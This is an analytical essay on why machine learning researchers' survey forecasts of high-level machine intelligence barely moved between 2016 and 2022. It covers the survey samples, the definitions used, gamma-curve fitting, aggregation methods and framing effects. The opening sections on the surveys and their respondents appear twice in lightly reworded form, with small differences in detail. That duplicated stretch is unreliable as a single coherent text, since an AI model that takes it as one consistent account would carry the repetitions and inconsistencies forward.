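# Why machine learning researchers' forecasts of human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022

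## The surveys and the result to be explained

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, people who publish machine learning research estimate when machines will be able to do various things, including everything that human workers do. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A separate group of academics ran a closely related survey in 2019. One result is a date for human-level AI, the year by which the researchers, taken together, give machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task.

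In 2016 that year was 2061. In the summer of 2022 it was 2060.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI or something like it, the first published in 1972. Most used their own wording and their own pool of experts, which makes it hard to tell a change of opinion from a change of question. The AI Impacts series is unusual because its organisers asked nearly the same kind of researcher nearly the same questions several times, so if the forecast date barely changes between its surveys, that needs explaining.

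### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them replied. Machine learning researchers present much of their best work at conferences, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) describes these two as among the premier venues for peer-reviewed research in the field. Because the conferences' author lists are public, the surveyors also knew exactly whom they had invited and could look up those who did not reply.

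Machine learning is only part of AI, and roboticists and cognitive scientists mostly publish elsewhere, so this sample may not represent the wider field. As a check, the 2018 paper by Grace and colleagues cites a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who put an almost identical question to a wider group. The median answer was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, while the most comparable figure from the machine learning authors was 2057. The narrow sample seems to have made little difference on this question. In 2023, AI Impacts also surveyed authors from four more publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newcomers' 50% date differed from that of the NeurIPS and ICML authors by about three months.

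Zhang led the 2019 survey. The team again included Dafoe, along with several new colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions. They invited 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 responses, only 296 of which contained usable forecasts. They also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

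AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the survey as a rerun of the 2016 one, with almost all the questions identical. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun started with the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, left a random half for another team that wanted to run its own survey, and contacted about 4,271 of the rest. They received 738 responses, some partial.

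The field had grown so much that half of the 2021 authors came to more than twice the number of people AI Impacts had contacted in 2016. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, so most of the later respondents must have been new to it. The claim that researchers' forecasts barely moved is therefore based on two largely different groups of people. Individuals could have changed their minds a good deal without changing the aggregate forecast.

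Response rates fell from 21% in 2016 to 20% in 2019, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For comparison, Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys with a median rate of 26%, in which larger mailing lists drew lower rates. The more serious worry is that people who reply may think differently from those who don't. The organisers tried to limit this by keeping the invitations vague about the surveys' content. They also compared respondents with non-respondents on public information such as citations, gender and region. In 2016 the differences were small. In 2019 respondents were more likely to work in academia and had somewhat lower citation impact. In 2023 people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

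I would not call that a trivial gap, since companies train the largest models.

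## The surveys and the result to be explained

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, people who publish machine learning research estimate when machines will be able to do various things, including everything that human workers do. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A separate group of academics ran a closely related survey in 2019. The results include a date for human-level AI, defined as the year by which the researchers, taken together, give a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task.

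In 2016 that year was 2061. In the summer of 2022 it was 2060.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI or something like it, the first published in 1972. Definitions varied between surveys, which makes it hard to tell whether opinions changed or only the question did. AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions of nearly the same kind of researcher several times, so a forecast date that doesn't change across its surveys is at least a finding that needs explaining.

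### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Machine learning researchers present much of their best work at conferences, and Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe these two as among the premier venues for peer-reviewed research in the field. The conferences' author lists are also public, so the surveyors could look up the researchers who did not reply.

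Machine learning is only part of AI, and this sample may not represent the whole field because roboticists and cognitive scientists mostly publish elsewhere. As a check, the 2018 paper by Grace and colleagues cites a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who put an almost identical question to a wider group. His AI experts gave a median of 2061 and his roboticists 2065, against 2057 for the most comparable figure from the machine learning authors. The narrow sample seems not to have mattered much for this question. AI Impacts made a second check possible in 2023 by adding authors from four more publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that the added authors' 50% date differed from that of the NeurIPS and ICML authors by about three months.

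Zhang ran the 2019 survey with Noemi Dreksler, Dafoe and four others. They invited 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 responses, but only 296 contained usable forecasts. They also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the organization's 2016 survey with almost all the questions unchanged. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun started with the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. They left a random half to another team running its own survey, contacted about 4,271 of the rest, and received 738 responses, some partial.

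The field had grown so much that half of the 2021 authors came to more than twice the number of people AI Impacts had contacted in 2016. With 738 respondents in 2022 against 352 in 2016, most of the later respondents must have been new to the survey. The claim that researchers' forecasts barely moved therefore compares two largely different groups, and individuals could have changed their minds a good deal without changing the overall forecast.

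Response rates fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. Both are below the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys cited in the later paper by Grace and colleagues, but that analysis also found that larger mailing lists tended to draw lower rates. The more serious worry is that people who reply may think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to limit this by keeping its invitations vague about the survey's content. Both teams also compared respondents with non-respondents on public information such as citations, gender and region. In 2016 the differences were small. In 2019 respondents were more likely to work in academia and had somewhat lower citation impact. In 2023 people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

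That last gap matters because companies train the largest models. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the 2024 survey, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the sample comes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a different possibility, that expert surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Comparing citation counts cannot settle this. But a bias of constant size would shift the date the same way in every survey, so although it could make 2060 wrong, it could not by itself explain why the forecast barely moved.

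### What they put a date on

AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than "AGI". HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition came with two instructions, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces as respondents saw them. A third instruction came with the request for a forecast.

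The first instruction was to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as "being accepted as a jury member". Without this instruction, HLMI might never count as having arrived, because law or custom reserves some roles for people however good machines become.

Respondents also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", which meant giving the date when machines could do the work, even though employers may not buy them until long afterward. Someone who expects hospitals to take twenty years to accept robot surgeons should leave those twenty years out.

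Finally, respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who fears that a war or an economic collapse will halt the field should set that fear aside when answering. The headline dates are therefore conditional, and a forecast that allowed for such disasters would presumably come out later. (It isn't clear whether a government ban on large AI projects would count as a disruption. Respondents had to decide that for themselves.)

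Even with these allowances, the definition is very hard to meet. "Every task" includes manual work as well as office work, and a machine that matches people but costs more doesn't qualify. Read literally, the definition rules out HLMI as long as machines fall short on even one task, though some respondents may well have read it less literally.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term, used for anything from a system that can handle most office jobs to one that surpasses every human expert. Grace and colleagues wrote in their 2018 paper that HLMI was meant to capture the widely discussed ideas of "human-level AI" or "general AI", as opposed to narrow AI built for one purpose. They adapted the definition from an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had described a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.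 AI Impacts deliberately raised the standard, partly out of concern that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. That may be part of why its 2016 survey produced later dates than previous surveys, whose medians ran from 2035 to 2050.

HLMI is thus more demanding than AGI in most senses of the term, so AGI should come first. But HLMI is easier in one respect. Its definition refers to machines in the plural, so a large collection of specialised systems would satisfy it even if none of them were general. The 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treats these surveys as evidence on "AGI-related milestones", which seems about right.

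In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked their main sample about *human-level* machine intelligence, meaning that machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Unlike HLMI, this definition has no cost requirement and allows machines to fall short on up to a tenth of the tasks, so in principle it should be met sooner. Only the people who had already answered in 2016 saw the original definition again.

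### The dates beside the models

Two releases by OpenAI, the American AI company, help show what the respondents could have known. In May 2020 it published GPT-3, a large language model that could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that made a model of this kind available to the general public.

The 2016 survey predates both GPT-3 and ChatGPT by years. The 2019 survey also predates both, but by a smaller margin. Most of its answers came in between 16 September and 13 October 2019, but a technical error had left some questions off the forms that part of the sample received. The team collected answers to a corrected form from 10 to 14 March 2020, about two months before GPT-3. Only the 2022 survey falls between the two releases. It opened two years after GPT-3 and closed on 3 August, almost four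 months before ChatGPT.

In the table below, the figures in brackets count the forecasts of HLMI, or of its 2019 counterpart. They are much smaller than the totals mainly because AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of the questions, and because many people in 2019 skipped the forecasting part. The bracketed figure for 2016 predates data cleaning.

| Survey | Field dates | Respondents (forecasts) | Response rate | Definition used | Published 50% date |
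|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May–28 June 2016 | 352 (259) | 21% | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019, main sample | 16 September–13 October 2019; corrected form 10–14 March 2020 | 524 (289) | 20% | Human-level: over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | 738 (461) | 17% | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2060 |
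| 2023 | 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 (1,714) | 15% | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2047 |

Some sources give other dates for the same surveys, such as 2059 for 2022 and 2057 or 2058 for 2016, because analysts have calculated them in different ways. The differences are too small to change the finding that the forecasts barely moved.

AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own, since the wording changed and answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. The figures of 2061, 2060 and 2060 are therefore not a reliable trend line, and the clean comparison is between 2016 and 2022.

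The forecast date barely moved, although the wait until that date became shorter. The 50% point was 45 years away in 2016 and about 37 years away in 2022. AI Impacts accurately reported that the timeline had become roughly eight years shorter in six years, but six of those eight years were due to the passage of time.

Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022, two years after their field produced GPT-3, gave almost the same date for human-level AI as those surveyed in 2016, while many AI safety researchers and forecasting platforms moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. Why the surveyed researchers' date barely moved in those years is an open question. It moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Portfolio reports a date of 2042 from answers given in December 2024.

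## How the answers become a single date

A date such as 2060 is the result of a calculation. Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each linking a probability to a number of years. Analysts turned each person's pairs into a curve, combined the curves, and found the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) says that the two key steps are fitting the curves and combining them, and that both require judgement. Analysts combined the curves in the same way for the 2016 and 2022 surveys but used a different method for the 2019 survey.

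### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts (2022) asked respondents for the three pairs in one of two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The headline date combines both groups' answers, although the version affects how people answer.

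To pool them, the analysts need each person's probability for every future year, and three points don't supply that. So they assume that each person's beliefs follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times:

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the probability that HLMI has arrived within t years. The two numbers that vary from person to person are the shape, k, and the scale, θ, which is in years. (Γ is the gamma function, a constant once k is known. It makes the curve approach exactly 100%.)

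The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles every date. The shape determines how the probability builds up. With a shape of 1, the formula reduces to the exponential curve F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). On this curve, if HLMI has not arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same. With a shape above 1, the chance is low in the first years and then climbs, which might suit someone who thinks that several advances have to come first. Two people can therefore share a 50% date and disagree about the near future. If both give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years, a shape of 1 gives a 10% chance after about 8 years and 90% after 166, while a shape of 4 gives 10% after 24 years and 90% after 91.

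A computer then searches for the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three answers. Because only two numbers can be adjusted to fit three answers, the curve usually doesn't match all three exactly. Zhang and colleagues tabulate the 2016 answers of 27 people who had the fixed-probabilities version and later took part again. Their median answers were 17 years for a 10% chance, 47 for 50% and 97 for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 2.6 and a scale of 20.7 years fits these medians well, giving 9%, 50% and 89% at those points.

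The date depends much more on the curve for people who had the fixed-years version. Another 22 of the returning participants had answered that version in 2016, and their median answers were 2% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 22% within 40. Someone who answered like this never named a year for 50%, so the analysts infer one by extending a gamma curve past year 40. A curve fitted to those three medians reaches 50% after roughly 85 years, more than twice the longest period the question mentioned.

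### Two ways to combine the curves

Grace and colleagues used the mean-probabilities method in their 2018 paper on the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts used it again for 2022. For each future year, they took the probability from each respondent's curve and calculated the ordinary average. These averages form a new curve, the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%.

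If you pick a respondent at random and then draw an arrival date at random from that person's curve, there is a 50% chance that it falls before the headline date. The headline date is a different quantity from the median respondent's answer, which is the middle one when everyone's 50% dates are sorted from earliest to latest.

It also differs from the average of everyone's dates, which would be useless here. Among the 27 people above, the median wait for a 50% chance was 47 years, but a few enormous answers pulled the mean up to 453. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of such answers, because even the most extreme sceptic can't give a probability below zero.

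In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined the parameters of the curves instead. In their median-parameters method, they took the median of the respondents' shapes and the median of their scales, then drew a single gamma curve with those two values. Their written plan, made before the analysis, was to use the mean-probabilities method. They switched because earlier research on forecasting suggested that the new method produces more accurate forecasts, and because it is simpler to compute and less affected by outliers. They also wanted to avoid pulling the probabilities toward the middle. If one person gives a 95% chance of arrival by some year and another gives 30%, the average is about 63%, and across many people such averages make the combined curve flatter than most of the individual ones. They still ran the planned method as a check.

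Three imaginary respondents show the difference. All have exponential curves (shape 1), and their 50% points are 20, 50 and 100 years away.

| Respondent | 50% point | Scale | Probability of arrival within 44 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 years | 28.9 years | 78% |
| B | 50 years | 72.1 years | 46% |
| C | 100 years | 144.3 years | 26% |
| Mean-probabilities method | about 44 years | – | 50% |
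| Median-parameters method | 50 years | 72.1 years | 46% |

The mean-probabilities method gives 44 years because the three curves' probabilities at that point, 78%, 46% and 26%, average 50%. The median-parameters method gives 50 years because the curves all have the same shape and B's scale is the median. The mean-probabilities curve also rises more slowly, reaching 10% in year 6 and 90% in year 205, compared with years 8 and 166 for the median-parameters curve.

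If C instead puts the 50% point 1,000 years away, the mean-probabilities date moves from 44 years away to 62, while the median-parameters date stays at 50. Zhang and colleagues wanted this resistance to outliers.

Opposite shifts in individual forecasts can cancel out in the mean-probabilities date, and this could have happened between 2016 and 2022. Suppose instead that C stays at 100 years, while A moves from 20 years to 10 and B from 50 to 90. A now expects HLMI in half the time and B in nearly twice the time, but the mean-probabilities date is still 44 years. The median-parameters date rises from 50 years to 90.

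The median-parameters method may not give the median respondent's answer either. Because it takes the two medians separately, it can combine one person's shape with another person's scale and produce a date that no respondent gave. Suppose three people have shapes of 1, 4 and 10 and scales of 100, 5 and 10 years. Their curves reach 50% at about 69, 18 and 97 years, so the middle respondent's answer is 69. The median shape is 4 and the median scale is 10, and the curve with those values reaches 50% at about 37 years. The example uses numbers chosen to show the problem clearly, and the gap may be smaller in real data.

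### Which dates can be compared

Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method to compare them with the 2019 answers. They got a 50% date of 2058 instead of 2061.

| Survey | Mean-probabilities method | Median-parameters method |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2058 |
| 2019, main sample | close to 2060 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 (2059 on AI Impacts' page) | – |
| 2023 | 2047 | – |

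Dates can be compared fairly only when they were calculated by the same method. From 2016 to 2022, the mean-probabilities date moved one or two years earlier. From 2016 to 2019, the median-parameters date moved two years later, although the definition of the target had also changed. The apparent two-year delay between the 2058 date for 2016 and the 2060 date for 2022 comes from mixing the methods.

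Zhang and colleagues report that the two methods give nearly the same 50% date for the 2019 survey. Under the mean-probabilities method, the date would therefore have stayed about the same or moved slightly earlier between 2016 and 2019, whereas under the other method it moved two years later. This change is too small to be meaningful, because its direction can depend on the method.

The methods differ more at the early end of the curve. For 2016, the mean-probabilities curve reaches 10% in 2025 and the median-parameters curve reaches it in 2032. This gap is consistent with the way averaging probabilities flattens the curve, since a minority who expect HLMI very soon can lift the average to 10% while most people's own figures are still lower. Comparing 10% dates from different analyses therefore requires even more care than comparing 50% dates.

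The 2016 survey also yielded a third date, 2057, which involves no fitted curve. According to AI Impacts, it is the median response from people who had the fixed-probabilities version and so estimated directly how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance. Earlier surveys used this form of the question, so 2057 is the natural figure to compare with theirs, but it leaves out everyone who had the fixed-years version.

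The two dates for 2022 are harder to explain. AI Impacts calculated a wait of 36.6 years, rounded it to 37 and gave the year as 2059. Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper gives 2060 for the same survey, although it also describes the forecast as 37 years away. Both analyses average the individual curves, so the extra year cannot come from how they combined them, and neither publication explains it. The 2025 paper also gives two dates for the 2016 forecast of when machines could do every occupation, 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. Differences this small are best treated as noise in the reporting.

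### Impossible answers and "never"

Before fitting any curves, AI Impacts removes answers that make no sense. The most common error is a probability that falls over time. Someone who gives 60% for 10 years, 30% for 20 and 10% for 40 has probably divided 100% among three periods. The question asks for the chance that HLMI exists by each date, which cannot fall as the date gets later. If the same person also gave a set of probabilities that rises but adds up to 100%, such as 20%, 30% and 50%, AI Impacts discards that set too, assuming the person made the same mistake again. It keeps sets that add up to 100% from people who never gave falling probabilities.

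In 2022, the organisers excluded 92 answers for falling probabilities and 27 for probabilities that added up to 100%. They dropped another 79 as incomplete and 21 because a year or a probability was not a number. These exclusions removed at most 219 of the 5,218 answers, or about 4%, across all the questions about when AI would reach a milestone. If the HLMI question lost a similar share, restoring those answers would change the average probability in any year by at most about four percentage points. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues dropped 12 people for probabilities that did not rise over time and 2 for unintelligible text. Far more people, 214, had skipped the forecasting questions.

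AI Impacts edited some answers to make them usable. For example, when a respondent was asked for a number of years and typed "2033", AI Impacts assumed this was a calendar year and converted it to a number of years.

AI Impacts kept answers of "never", but fitting a curve requires a number. For the 2022 survey, the organisers replaced "never" with the longest time that any other respondent had given. For 2023 they used 100 million years. Grace and colleagues say that their results did not depend on the exact figure, and the example of the three imaginary respondents shows why. Changing C's answer from 1,000 years to "never" moves the mean-probabilities date only from 62 years to 66, because C was already adding almost nothing to the average in the years that decide the date.

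The method cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive, because every gamma curve climbs toward 100% over time. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 60, and says the chance will never reach 90%. Any gamma curve that passes near the first two answers will be at practically 100% after 100 million years, but the person may have meant that the chance levels off at 80%.

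Zhang and colleagues think this partly explains why their combined curve is so steep, and they advise caution about its far end. They also drew a smoothed line through the raw answers using LOESS, which doesn't assume a gamma shape, and that line rose more gradually. The gamma assumption affects the 50% date less than the 90% date, but it still matters because some respondents' 50% points are themselves extrapolations.

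### A narrow interval around a wide disagreement

The published charts show a shaded 95% confidence interval around the aggregate forecast. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of respondents from the real one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the aggregate curve. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the interval for each year spans the middle 95% of the results. A wide interval means the aggregate forecast would probably have been different if other researchers from the same population had happened to reply.

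That describes the average and gives very little information about how far people agree. If 1,000 copies each of A, B and C had answered, the interval around 44 years would be tiny, but their 50% points would still be 20, 50 and 100 years away. The number of HLMI forecasts nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, which would by itself make the interval roughly half as wide. Grace and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that the narrower band for 2023 reflects the larger sample and that predictions had not converged.

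Respondents disagreed widely. The 22 people who had the fixed-years version in 2016 gave HLMI an average probability of 42% within 40 years, but the median was 22%, so some must have answered far above the average. In the full 2016 survey, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a combined 50% date 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America gave one 74 years away. That 44-year gap is much larger than the change of a year or two between 2016 and 2022.

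Respondents may not realise how far apart they are. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and only 10% said "a lot".

Adamczewski prefers a chart that shows how much the experts disagree by plotting the median response and the range that covers the middle half of the experts. The LessWrong post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* reproduces this chart.

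## How the wording changes the date

Some of the disagreement between respondents comes from the wording of the questionnaire. In each survey, the organisers randomly gave people different versions of logically the same question, or nearly the same, and the answers differed by years or decades. This is a framing effect, a difference caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks about.

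Researchers' forecasts depend on whether they have to give years or probabilities, and on whether they are thinking about tasks or occupations. Both framing effects are far larger than the one-year change between 2016 and 2022, so either could have hidden a real change of opinion or made opinion seem to change slightly when it hadn't.

### Years or probabilities

Answers under the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings are points on the same probability curve. A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years should answer "40" when asked how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 40 years. Grace and colleagues (2018) call the two framings logically equivalent, but they found that respondents don't treat them that way.

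Respondents in 2016 were randomly assigned to give either years or probabilities, and AI Impacts published the median answers. Those asked for years gave 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. Those asked for probabilities gave 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. The median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years was therefore 50% in one half of the sample and 30% in the other.

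These medians come directly from the answers, without curve fitting. So extending the fixed-years group's curves past year 40 may widen the gap between the two groups' 50% dates, but it can't be the whole cause.

AI Impacts found the same effect for most of the narrower tasks and occupations in the survey, not only for HLMI. It had also seen the effect among people who weren't machine learning researchers, in most of the questions it had tested earlier on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

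Grace and colleagues measured the effect in the 2016 answers with a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the region where people had studied. It predicted the natural logarithm of the number of years each person forecast until a 50% chance of HLMI. The fixed-probabilities framing had a coefficient of −0.341 (p = 0.044), so people given that framing forecast waits about 29% shorter (e^(−0.341) ≈ 0.71) than otherwise similar people given the fixed-years framing.

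Zhang and colleagues ran a similar regression on their main sample in 2019 and got a coefficient of −0.570. They report that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines "57% shorter", which misreads the coefficient. If P is the wait under the fixed-probabilities framing and Y the wait under the fixed-years framing, then:

ln P − ln Y = −0.570

P / Y = e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

1 − 0.57 = 0.43

The wait was 57% as long, or about 43% shorter. A log coefficient approximates the percentage change only when it is small. For example, a coefficient of −0.05 means about 5% shorter. The mistake of reading −0.57 as 57% shorter is easy to miss because a coefficient of −0.57 leaves about 57% of the original wait.

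(Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as the log of the "year" in which the probability reaches 50%. It must be the number of years from the survey, because the log of 2060 is 7.6 and the intercepts of their three models lie between 2.9 and 4.2.)

They also warn that none of the significant results in these regressions would survive a correction for the number of comparisons. The 2019 coefficient would be weak evidence on its own, but the effect appears in the same direction in the surveys before and after that year's.

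The largest sample comes from 2023. Grace and colleagues applied the mean-probabilities method to each framing separately. The 50% date was 2057 (34 years away) for the 837 people given the fixed-years framing and 2040 (17 years away) for the 875 given the fixed-probabilities framing.

| Survey | Basis of comparison | Fixed-probabilities wait as a share of the fixed-years wait | Approximate 95% range |
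|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Regression on individual answers | 71% | 51–99% |
| 2019, main sample | Regression on individual answers | 57% | 39–83% |
| 2023 | Aggregate forecast for each framing | 50% | – |

The ranges for 2016 and 2019, which come from the standard errors of the coefficients, overlap so much that the apparent growth of the effect may be due to chance. The 2023 figure comes from a different calculation.

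It's unclear why the framings produce different forecasts, and Zhang and colleagues list the question as one for future research. One guess, which the surveys don't test, is that the fixed-probabilities framing encourages people to assume that HLMI will become 90% likely at some point, because they have to say when. People given the fixed-years framing can give a low probability for all three years.

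When Grace and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper, they found no clear guidance on which framing produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over both. The later AI Impacts surveys did the same. This is reasonable when there is no basis for choosing, but it makes the headline date a compromise between two quite different answers. In 2023 the combined forecast was a wait of 24 years, which neither half of the sample would have produced alone.

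### Tasks or occupations

The second effect is much larger. AI Impacts randomly assigned most respondents to forecast HLMI and others to answer a set of questions about jobs, ending with one about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines can do the whole job without help, better and more cheaply than people. FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The instructions about human advantages and feasibility were the same as for HLMI.

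FAOL ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and carrying them out. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of a surgeon's tasks, and those of every other occupation. Machines that can do every occupation might still not be able to do every task, because some tasks may belong to no existing occupation. AI Impacts therefore treats HLMI as the event that logically has to come last. FAOL is also slightly easier to satisfy because its wording requires only that suitable machines "could be built".

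A literal reading of "every task" would include deciding what to do next. That weakens the objection that a job is more than a list of tasks because someone has to make such decisions and take responsibility for the result.

Their forecasts put FAOL much later than HLMI in every AI Impacts survey:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% date for FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
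| Gap between them | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| 10% date for FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Number of FAOL forecasts | 97 | 202 | 774 |

(The alternative 2016 date of 2138 probably comes from rounding. In their 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues give a wait of 120 years in the abstract and 122 in the main text.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 28 years later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier. Anyone who followed only the FAOL question would have concluded that machine learning researchers had become much more sceptical, even though GPT-3 came out in that period.

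### What might cause the gap

Grace and colleagues (2025) say they do not know what explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. They point to two differences in the questionnaire: the questions about jobs that lead up to FAOL and an instruction that only the HLMI respondents received. They also suggest that respondents may see the two events as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They report no experiment that separates these possibilities.

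In the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts published in full, respondents who got the FAOL question first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave forecasts for that before forecasting FAOL. Respondents who got the HLMI question went straight from the definition to the forecast.

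The 2016 survey used a similar sequence. These are its median answers, in years, under the fixed-probabilities framing:

| Event | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Occupation the respondent named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 |
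| HLMI (other respondents) | 15 | 40 | 100 |

Respondents gave nearly the same answers for FAOL as for the late-automated job. Naming such a job just before the FAOL question may therefore have made them think of the hardest case and forecast a later date. In 2023, the jobs they named were most often in the category "computer and mathematical", followed by the sciences, so many seem to have thought of work close to their own.

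But the match doesn't prove that naming the job caused the late dates. Occupations aren't all automatable until the last one is, so anyone who expects that one to take 100 years *should* give about 100 years for FAOL. The request may have helped people answer consistently, and the HLMI respondents may have given early dates because nothing prompted them to think about hard cases.

Asking respondents to name a job also can't explain the whole gap, because part of it appears earlier in the sequence. The median wait for a 50% chance of automating AI research was 50 years, ten years longer than the wait for HLMI, even though HLMI includes the ability to do AI research. Thinking about a particular job seems enough to make some respondents more cautious. Alternatively, the easy jobs at the start of the list may have made AI research look hard by comparison.

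Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science. People forecasting FAOL could therefore allow for such a disruption, which would make their dates later.

The missing instruction probably contributes to the gap, but it can't plausibly explain all of it. In 2016, under the fixed-years framing, the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. To produce that difference alone, respondents would have to expect a disruption to prevent automation in 999 of every 1,000 cases where it would otherwise have arrived. Survey answers as small as 0.01% are not precise, but even if the true figure were 1%, disruption would have to prevent nine cases in ten.

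A simple experiment could separate these causes. The organisers could ask one random group about FAOL with no questions about jobs before it, a second with only the questions about the four named occupations before it, and a third with the instruction about disruption added. Until someone does this, the gap reflects the combined effect of the whole set of questions, and there is no reliable way to divide it among the parts.

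A third way of asking gives a date closer to the HLMI forecast. Respondents estimated how far their own research area had moved toward human-level performance since they joined it, and how long that had taken. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area in the 2023 survey would reach human-level performance in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because human-level performance in half of the research areas would not mean human-level performance at every task.

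### What this does to the trend

Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They argue that if a seemingly unimportant change of wording moves the date by decades, even the aggregate answer to any one version is a poor guide to when the event will happen. This is a strong objection to the *level* of the forecast, because AI Impacts' choice of HLMI as its headline question is not a good reason to believe 2060 rather than 2164.

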